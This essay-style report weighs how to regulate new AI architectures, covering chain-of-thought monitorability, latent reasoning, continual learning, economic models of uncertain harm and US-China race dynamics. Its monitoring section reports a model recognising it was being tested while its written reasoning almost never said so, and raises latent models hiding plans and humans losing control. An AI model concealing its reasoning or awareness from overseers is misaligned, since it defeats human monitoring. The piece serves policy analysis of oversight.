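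*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes four indicators. Two concern whether the reasoning text reads naturally and whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two concern how well monitoring works, including how much access to the reasoning improves it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them. A legislature that required all four would therefore be asking for disclosures that companies have shown they can produce.

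Outside verification also depends on employees feeling free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about the monitorability of its models. According to Understanding AI, two of them said the company had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, staff at any AI company might now hesitate to speak frankly to an outside reviewer. Legal protection for those conversations would make Redwood's scheme much more credible.

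### Could people monitor latent reasoning in other ways?

Some evidence suggests that losing models' written reasoning would matter less than its defenders fear. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that write out their reasoning with models that reason latently, on maths and question answering. The researchers added hints to the problems, such as a leaked answer or the user's stated opinion, and checked whether a monitor could detect when the model relied on them. The monitors' success depended more on the type of task and on their access to the model's internal numbers than on whether the model had written out its reasoning.

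If that result holds generally, a regulator should worry less about text and more about who can look inside the model. However, relying on a hint is a simple kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers present it only as a proxy. An agent that works for hours with access to real computer systems could misbehave in many ways that a test like this doesn't cover.

A more speculative argument is that latent models could be easier to interpret than current ones. A latent model may put a whole thought into one list of numbers, so a researcher would have a single object to decode. An ordinary model spreads the thought over many words that all affect one another, and further training may make those words misleading. But one list of numbers could also hold several thoughts at once, which might make it harder to decode.

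Anthropic has had some success at decoding ordinary models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool with two parts, one that turns a model's internal numbers into an English description and one that tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognised it was being tested more than 5% of the time. In most of them, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this. So written reasoning already leaves out things an overseer would want to know, and other methods can recover some of them.

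This is encouraging, but a description that sounds plausible and lets a program rebuild the numbers could still be wrong about what the model is thinking. The tool also requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone who has the chain of thought can read it. Pachocki wants to combine the two kinds of monitoring. A sensible rule would require a developer to show, before adopting latent reasoning, that its internal monitoring catches at least as much as reading a chain of thought does on the same tests. That would let the research continue and put the burden of proof on the company that wants to give up the readable chain of thought.

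### Models that go on learning after their test

Continual learning causes a different problem, because the model may change substantially within a few months of being tested. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say that catastrophic forgetting has held it back. When a model learns a new task, it tends to get worse at old ones. If researchers overcame this, models could keep their knowledge up to date and adapt to each user.

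Models that keep learning after deployment could also become unsafe. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a malicious user might feed such a model harmful data, or that the model might lose its safety training as it learns other things. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly in January, then deploys it in a hospital and a bank. By June, the two versions could have different parameters from each other and from the model that passed. The January results would still be some evidence about both versions, but nobody would know how strong that evidence was without testing again.

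Continual learning could also weaken the first check. A commenter on the September essay argues that even a fairly modest version would store what the model had learned as numbers instead of written notes, and that the numbers could build on one another with no fixed limit on depth. The model might still write a chain of thought for each task while relying on a growing body of experience that nobody could read.

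Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring after release, but say much depends on how developers implement continual learning. A regulator could ask for new tests after a model has changed by a certain amount, or require the developer to keep an earlier version as a fallback. Both measures would be manageable for one shared model that its developer updates every month, but far harder to apply to a million personal copies that each learn every day. It may therefore make sense to permit shared models of this kind much sooner than personal ones.

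### Capability added to a finished model

A model can become more capable after release without changing its own parameters. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains". The simplest way to get them is to let the model use more compute on each problem. They cite an open model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, thanks to a new way of combining its attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

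Better software around a model can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone publishes a method like this, anyone can copy it. Some users can also add resources the developer never had. For instance, a government might combine a model with classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

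Developers already try to test for some of these gains before release. To find them all, they would have to guess every technique that millions of users might come up with later, and a model's maximum capability keeps rising as people invent new ones. Goemans and colleagues say developers are increasingly asking only what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time. They also propose that developers retest released models when a new technique appears, and forecast how much capability is still untapped. Forecasts look most promising for extra compute, where researchers have begun to find regular trends, and least promising for restricted data.

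Their other proposals focus less on the model itself. A company that builds a much more capable agent on top of someone else's model could be required to assess that agent. Rules could cover all of a developer's internal procedures, including a review whenever it allows a model to reason for much longer. Cloud providers could look for suspicious patterns in how customers use compute, though Goemans and colleagues acknowledge serious legal, commercial and privacy obstacles.

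Critics could reply that the base model still limits what anyone can do with it, and Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the striking examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They want to add to model testing, not replace it. They argue that each new generation of cheap models lets ordinary users do more, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if frontier models don't improve. This is a persuasive reason to keep testing models after release, but a weaker reason to restrict research into new techniques, many of which a small team could develop without a regulator noticing.

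A looped model with an adjustable number of loops would also weaken existing safeguards. If its developer tested it at three loops and later ran it at thirty, the tests would have measured a much less capable system, even though the model's parameters had not changed. A regulator could address this fairly easily by requiring developers to test at the highest setting at which the model still improves, and to test again before going beyond it.

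## How can unknown harm be weighed against expected benefit?

Testing a model at its highest setting helps only with harms that tests can find. A regulator may have to decide about a new architecture before anyone knows its worst effects, and holding it back means giving up benefits that are often just as uncertain. Economists have modeled this choice in several ways and reached different conclusions, mainly because their assumptions differ about how people discover harm and whether they can undo it.

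### Two architectures and an unknown harm

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models an economy with two competing architectures, A and B, over two periods. At the start of each period, a fixed pool of scientists divides its research effort between the architectures. More effort on an architecture makes success more likely, with diminishing returns, and a success raises that architecture's quality by one step, Δ. Firms then choose which architecture to use. Some industries are better suited to A and others to B, so having both is useful.

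Either architecture might harm people outside the firms that use it. The harm is either zero or δ, and each architecture initially has the same probability, μ, of being harmful. The harm an industry does with an architecture is proportional to the output it gets from it, so quality and harm can be compared directly.

Suppose that each successful step adds 1 to an architecture's benefit per unit of use (Δ = 1), and that the architecture has a 40% chance (μ = 0.4) of causing harm of 1.5 per unit of use (δ = 1.5). After one successful step, the benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so the architecture is worth using on average. If it proves harmful, each unit of use causes a net loss of 0.5, and firms should stop using it unless a second step raises its benefit to 2.

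In this model people learn about harm only by using an architecture, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show. If harm appears, the question is settled. If none appears, μ falls according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

new μ = μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]

Here I is the share of the economy that used the architecture. If half the economy uses A and nobody sees any harm, the new μ is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the whole economy used it, μ would fall to zero.

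That is a generous view of how much a period without observed harm proves. If use revealed harm only half as often as Gans assumes, the same period would lower μ from 0.4 to only about 0.33. An AI system whose faults appear only in rare situations, or only after years, would be closer to this second case.

### Why a planner might improve the harmful architecture

Now suppose that only A advanced in the first period, the whole economy used it, and it turned out to be harmful. Nobody has used B, so its μ is unchanged. Gans asks how a planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would divide the scientists in the second period.

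Moving the scientists to B is only sometimes right. If research on A succeeds again, A will have a quality of 2 and a known harm of 1.5, for a net benefit of 0.5. If research on B succeeds, B will have a quality of 1 and an expected harm of 1.5μ, for a net benefit of 1 − 1.5μ. The two are equal when μ is 1/3, or (δ − Δ)/δ in general. If μ is 0.2, B's net benefit would be 0.7, so the planner puts most of the scientists there. If μ is 0.4, B's net benefit would be only 0.4, so the planner puts more of them into A.

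Gans calls this doubling down. The planner knows A is harmful and would abandon it if the research failed. But one more success would make A's benefits outweigh its harm, while B starts a step behind and could easily be just as harmful. The planner still assigns some scientists to each architecture, because returns diminish and because each suits some industries that would gain little from the other.

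The cut-off of 1/3 is probably too favourable to A. The model ends after the second period, so nobody can use what they learn from trying B. With more periods, that knowledge would be an extra reason to work on B.

### Why liability often beats a ban

Without regulation, scientists and firms ignore the harm. More than half the scientists work on A because it is the leading architecture and earns more. Gans compares four ways a regulator could respond at the start of the second period: a ban on research into A, a ban on using A, a tax on its use equal to the harm, and liability, which makes those who profit from an architecture pay for any harm it turns out to do.

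The table applies his formulas to the case above, with μ = 0.4. It assumes that research succeeds on every architecture that scientists still work on.

| Rule | Share of the economy using A | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on research into A | 50% | −0.04 |
| Ban on using A | 0% | 0.20 |
| Tax of 1.5 on using A | 33% | 0.32 |
| Liability, limited to the gain from use | 45% | 0.33 |
| Best possible | 56% | 0.34 |

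(The paper's own summary of the liability case has a plus sign where this calculation needs a minus, which looks like a misprint.)

The research ban does worst because it stops anyone from improving A while firms keep using the harmful version. A ban on use has the same effect on research, since nobody works on a product they can't sell, but it also stops the harm. The tax makes firms give up the first version of A and lets them use a better one if it is worth the cost.

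But Gans assumes that a regulator can tax only harm already demonstrated, so firms that use B pay nothing for the 40% chance that B is harmful too, and too many choose it. In this example, the best tax on A would be only 0.75, half the harm A does. Liability works better because firms that use B know they may have to pay later, so they take the risk into account before anyone can prove the harm.

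The table slightly understates how well the bans do, because they send every scientist to B and so make success there more likely. Gans shows that liability still does at least as well as the tax, and the tax at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on use may also be hard to maintain. If scientists improved A despite the ban, the government would have good reason to lift it, and scientists who expected this would keep working on A.

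Research bans do poorly in Gans's ranking, but that result depends on the existing version doing more harm than good. It may not count against plans like Barnett's, which would restrict new research but let people keep using existing models. Barnett worries that later, more capable systems will be the harmful ones, and Gans's ranking doesn't cover a ban that prevents a harmful version from ever existing.

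### Harm that outgrows the benefit

Gans assumes that harm is at most twice the quality step. If δ were 3, a second success would leave A with a quality of 2 and a harm of 3, so there would be no reason to double down. He accepts that harm this large strengthens the case for banning an architecture or research into it. At μ = 0.4, even trying an unknown architecture would then have an expected harm of 1.2 and a benefit of only 1. Trying it could still be worthwhile to find out whether it was safe, as long as μ wasn't too high.

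The model also keeps harm fixed while quality improves. That better fits a system that makes mistakes, since an improved version might well make no more of them. If a system is dangerous because it is capable, such as one that can break into computer networks, it is better to assume that harm grows with quality. If harm were always 1.5 times quality, the first version of A would lose 0.5 per unit of use and the second would lose 1, so research would make matters worse. The case for doubling down is therefore weakest for the architectures that most worry supporters of a ban.

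The easiest assumption to relax is that harm can be discovered only through use, and Gans considers a version in which research can also reveal it. The formula for μ is the same, except that the share of scientists who work on an architecture replaces the share of the economy that uses it. If half of them work on A and find nothing wrong, μ again falls from 0.4 to 0.25, but nobody outside the laboratory has taken any risk. This supports caution before release, and it is also a reason not to ban the research, which may be the safest way to find out whether an architecture is harmful.

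### What liability cannot pay for

Firms in this model can switch architectures freely between periods. Gans gives real cases where switching worked and others where it did not. Thomas Midgley invented leaded petrol and freon, and governments eventually made industry replace them with less harmful alternatives. Petrol cars have been much harder to replace, although people have known for decades that they pollute more than electric ones. In nuclear power, the choice of light-water reactors for submarines led private companies to develop the same design, and heavy-water reactors fell behind even though they were probably safer.

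Early use has a much higher expected harm when it can't be reversed. In the worked example, a firm that adopts A in the first period gains 0.4 on average. But there is a 40% chance that A is harmful, in which case society loses 0.5 in every later period if the firm can't stop using it. The expected loss of 0.2 a period cancels the gain after two more periods, and beyond that it would have been better if this firm had waited and let others find out. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position.

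Liability also works only if the responsible party can pay. Gans partly allows for this by limiting payments to what firms and developers gained from the technology, which is why liability falls slightly short of the ideal in the table. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $0.5 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would save everyone else far more. Compulsory insurance would help with damage somewhat larger than a company's assets, but insurers can also go bankrupt, and nobody could pay compensation for human extinction.

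A government therefore has good reason to use liability for ordinary harm and prior restriction for catastrophic harm. Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov draw a similar line in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, arguing that courts are well suited to technologies with an obvious risk because the parties to a lawsuit supply information about costs and benefits for free. Costs and benefits can't be calculated when nobody can foresee the harm, so regulation then needs another basis. One architecture could raise both kinds of problem. A court could work out how much customers lost when a latent-reasoning model wrongly refused them loans, but it would have little evidence for judging a complaint that such models might hide a plan.

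A regulator can also combine a tax with a quota. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers developers who know more than regulators and have little reason to share their beliefs honestly. It finds that a fixed tax on risky research, together with a hard quota on experiments, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns. The developer can still stop when it gets bad news, and the quota limits the damage if it continues.

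### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some industries that have adopted it can't go back. People learn about the danger only as time passes, so early use teaches them nothing and exposes more of the economy to harm that might be permanent.

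Their main condition is that the damage is at least as large as the technology's output and grows with its quality. Under that condition, industries should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. More surprisingly, industries should generally adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Faster growth means a disaster would do more damage. It also means more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it.

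In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries that have adopted the technology can't abandon it. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

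Those figures are illustrations. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best even for a technology that could do great damage.

The model also deals with the use of a technology, not research into it. In the model, the new technology keeps improving at the same rate even if no industry has adopted it, so waiting sacrifices little. A ban on research would slow that improvement and so sacrifice more than the delay in the model does. The result therefore supports a slow release of a new architecture much better than it supports a ban on developing one.

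Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-harm industries use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones wait. For example, a regulator might let a model that keeps learning after release recommend films several years before letting it run a power station. Firms wouldn't necessarily choose this order themselves, because a use that is disastrous for democracy, such as spreading disinformation, could still be profitable for a social media company.

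This policy would also make sense in Gans's model, because the low-harm industries would produce evidence for the others. The two models' implications differ more for a new architecture that nobody has used yet. If harm appears only through use, some people have to use the architecture before its harms are known, but if harm appears with time, nobody does. AI probably fits each model in part. People may not discover how criminals will use a system until it is widely available, whereas researchers can learn a good deal about how a system reasons while very few people have access to it.

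### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers the risk that AI causes human extinction. In his simplest model, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. He admits the risk figures are made up. Society has to decide how many years to use AI before switching it off for good.

The decision depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain from growth, so society should switch the AI off immediately.

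As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year, they should eventually stop taking it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction (log utility), they should stop after 40 years, when they would be 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction would be about 1 in 3. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

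A second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. These are the largest risks that Jones finds worth taking:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, satisfaction has a limit even for infinitely rich people, so infinite consumption justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does. But longer life can justify a much larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life.

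The same arithmetic gives a rough test for an architecture with more modest benefits. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a design that permanently raised consumption by 1% would justify an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 600. A regulator can't measure a risk that small for an untried design, but the calculation shows that even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a decent economic benefit.

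Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider it much worse, because extinction also ends all future generations. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer, which he took up later in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). Most scenarios in that paper justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. That could pay for a great deal of research, so regulators have options besides accepting today's risk or giving up the technology.

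### Precaution and the cost of delay

All these models need a probability of harm, and for a new architecture there may be no good way to estimate one. The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions without that estimate. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes it as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm, and counts the March 2023 "pause" letter as an example. In that letter, more than 1,000 researchers and executives asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no laboratory visibly did so.

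The precautionary principle is appealing because people who create a danger often have more to gain than those who would suffer from it. But it has no threshold for how plausible a harm must be. Almost any AI research could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, so a strict version of the principle would forbid nearly all of it.

Its critics usually object that delay can also cause irreparable harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most ambitious version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of the diseases that kill them. If it would have prevented all those deaths, a six-month delay would result in about 31 million deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would also be in danger without it.

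Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone, x, was below 97%, since (1 − x) × 1,400 must be greater than 40. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

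Waiting can still be right if it makes the launch safer. Under most of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best delay is at most a few years. An early launch is favoured if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which would mean permitting research into new architectures but being strict about release.

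Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the argument as general support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered, and that he had examined it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

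The numbers also concern superintelligence as a whole, whereas a regulator usually has to decide about one line of research. If refining the transformer would lead to the same medical advances a year later, a ban on its successor would only delay those advances by a year. The objection remains serious, because a year's delay could still mean many deaths. But those who make it need to show how much delay a particular restriction would cause, just as those who support the restriction need to show how much danger it would remove.

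### The value of being able to stop

When a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more, waiting has a value of its own because it lets them act on what they learn. Economists call this option value. It gives supporters of precaution a better reply than insisting that safety always comes first.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an architecture has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing permanent damage of 400. Releasing it now has a positive expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. If waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 95 but reveal for certain whether the architecture was dangerous, the regulator could refuse a dangerous one, and waiting would have a higher expected value of 0.9 × 95 = 85.5.

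The advantage of waiting shrinks as the year of study becomes less informative. If study would detect only half of dangerous architectures, waiting would be worth 65.5. If it would detect none, waiting would be worth 45.5, less than immediate release. Waiting is the better choice only if study would detect more than about 11% of dangerous architectures. Option value also depends on the damage being permanent. If people could withdraw a dangerous architecture after it had done only 20 of damage, immediate release would be worth 88, and waiting would not be worthwhile even for a perfect test.

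In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. The firm decides how far to scale the technology up, and can't scale it back down. It tends to go too fast because it may ignore some of the harm to others or keep an unusually large share of the gains. They show that a regulator can limit this with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives. No other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the firm might learn or weigh its gains. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

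The regulator can set the speed limit without knowing what the firm knows, but it needs its own estimate of the benefits and harms at each scale. That estimate is hard to make for a new architecture, because small tests can be poor predictors of what happens at large scale. Still, the result suggests a more useful option than simply permitting or banning the research. A regulator could allow experiments up to a certain size, look at what they show, and then decide whether to raise the cap.

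A ban on research preserves the option to stop, but it gives up everything people could have learned from small experiments. It therefore makes most sense when even a small experiment could do irreversible harm, or when people can learn what they need to know without experimenting. Publishing a method is also irreversible, even if the experiment behind it was small, so a regulator might reasonably allow a test but restrict publication of the result.

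Waiting can also give people time to make a technology safer, as well as to learn about it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much the safety gained by waiting depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The paper's main scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control.

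Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month and can accept a delay of at most 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Safety research would have to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a laboratory's compute, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

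Gan proposes that a laboratory spend the delay entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path. Growth in compute makes this easier. If compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late can do the same capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In the scenario, a version of this plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose all the value of their AI services over the first two years, and 13% of the total value over five years.

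In Gan's model, a delay reduces risk only if the time goes into safety work. Gan separates the risk of building a stronger AI system from the risk of keeping an existing one in use for another month. Slowing down doesn't make the next system less dangerous to build, and it adds months in which the current one could go wrong. A delay in which nobody learned how to make AI safer would therefore increase the total risk.

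## Does restricting research hand the lead to rivals?

Gan's plan limits the delay to a year because a longer one might let a rival catch up. Opponents of restriction often say a country shouldn't delay at all unless its rivals do too.

### The argument against restricting alone

A law against a new architecture stops only the people who obey it, and a government can't enforce it on developers in other countries. Researchers and investors who want to pursue the idea may move somewhere that allows it. A rival then gets the capability first, and the country that restricted the research has little influence over the consequences it must live with.

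The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in September 2026 against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (ITIF 2026). The think tank's president, Daniel Castro, said that China would not stop just because the US did, so the ban would give China a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks."

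That last point is Castro's best. If an architecture is dangerous wherever someone builds it, a ban that only moves the work abroad leaves Americans exposed to the danger without the benefits. But the bill would also direct the US to seek agreements to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Castro's statement omits this provision.

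Some people who want AI development to slow down also take the competitiveness argument seriously. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports restraint where safety requires it, but worries that democracies could give up their lead to authoritarian states, which might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an essay that called for a global slowdown. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China but also says that a slowdown needs China's cooperation. These positions are in tension, and China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a plan for containment.

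The claim that talent and investment would move has less support. Adam Thierer told a US House committee that light regulation in the 1990s encouraged entrepreneurs, investors and workers, and that the American digital economy's output exceeded $4 trillion by 2022. But internet companies had other advantages, and their success doesn't show that AI researchers would leave a country that restricted one line of work. Many might switch to another architecture instead, since that is easier than emigrating.

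### A game with two players

In this invented example, countries A and B each decide whether to permit or restrict research into a promising architecture. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B restricts | B permits |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A permits | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A gets 4 by permitting and 3 by restricting. If B permits, A gets 1 by permitting and 0 by restricting. A therefore does better by permitting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although they could have had 3 if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone like Castro, who expects advanced AI to do a great deal of good, might not accept that joint restriction is better than joint permission.

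Suppose the architecture could do serious harm in both countries, whoever builds it. Joint restriction might then be worth 4 to each country, and permitting while the other restricts only 3. If B restricts, A now does best by restricting too, but if B permits, A still does best by permitting. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A should restrict if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. If restricting alone were worth −2 instead of 0, because a rival could use its lead to do serious damage, A would need to be more than 75% sure.

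Which game two countries are playing depends partly on how much each would lose by holding back. Mild looping seems to be worth only about three months of ordinary progress, so a country that gave it up alone wouldn't lose much, but giving up something as useful as the transformer could be ruinous. The size of the lead matters too, since a country two years ahead can pause for one and still be in front. Joint restriction is more attractive when the danger to everybody is greater. If each country can see whether the other is complying, neither has to rely as much on trust.

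Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence could be a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to rush if it expects the other to rush. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a world they share at 70 and extinction at 0. If its rival holds back, rushing has an expected value of 50 and holding back has one of 63. If its rival rushes, holding back has an expected value of 16, and rushing has one of 33 if each side is equally likely to win.

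This result depends on both governments believing in the danger. If the country thought rushing alone carried a 30% risk instead of 50%, rushing would be worth 70, and it would rush even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back. Carlsmith accepts that a government that doesn't take the risk seriously may race whatever anyone else does. He adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will race has good reason to race itself.

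Hardly anyone would put the risk from a single new architecture as high as 50%, so the prisoner's dilemma probably describes most research restrictions better than the stag hunt does. The stag hunt is probably the better model for a ban on the most dangerous systems.

### How a race affects safety

Competitors may also take more risks than they would alone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing a lower s helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

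A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety a little raises that chance, but makes a disaster more likely if the team does win. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and µ = e = 1, s is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The paper's formulas give these risks at e = 1:

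| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More competitors make a disaster more likely in every row of the table, but they can make it less likely when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with µ = 1, halving enmity (e) reduces the risk from 50% to zero.

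The model gives some support to unilateral restriction. If one of two teams dropped out, the other would have no reason to skimp on safety. But the team that dropped out would get a payoff of only 1 − e, which is zero if it regards its rival's success as a disaster. The model also leaves out developers who would be careless even without competition.

Knowing rivals' capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if very small leads decide the race. If luck also plays a large part, public information is often safer, because rivals compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide.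 A duty to report what a new architecture can do might therefore reduce competition when one team is far ahead but increase it when rivals are close.

### How big is the American lead?

Observers disagree about the gap between American and Chinese developers. KPBS reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Amodei, however, writes as if the US has an edge worth protecting. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that President Trump is confident the US is ahead.

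Capabilities can spread to rivals quickly, however large the lead is. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT, which involves training their own models on the outputs of those models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

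Distillation copies what a finished model can do but doesn't reveal how it was built, so a developer that keeps its architecture secret could hold its lead in architecture for longer than its lead in capability. Distillation also slightly weakens the argument that restricting research hands the lead to rivals. If American developers don't build a more capable model, Chinese developers can't copy it and have to do more of the expensive research themselves.

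A leader that pauses gives its rivals a fixed target. Carlsmith uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Those times may be too long, because the rival only has to match an existing model, and Scher's estimate for catching up seems more relevant. He expects the compute needed to fall twentyfold each year, so the same two rivals would need about 9 and 18 months. However, Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause greatly reduces total research.

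The US also tries to protect its lead by limiting China's access to chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US would restrict sales of advanced chips. This works best while capability depends on having many chips. An architecture that needed far less compute would help the side with fewer chips, so if the US invented one and the method leaked, the US could end up worse off.

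### Why restraint is harder between states

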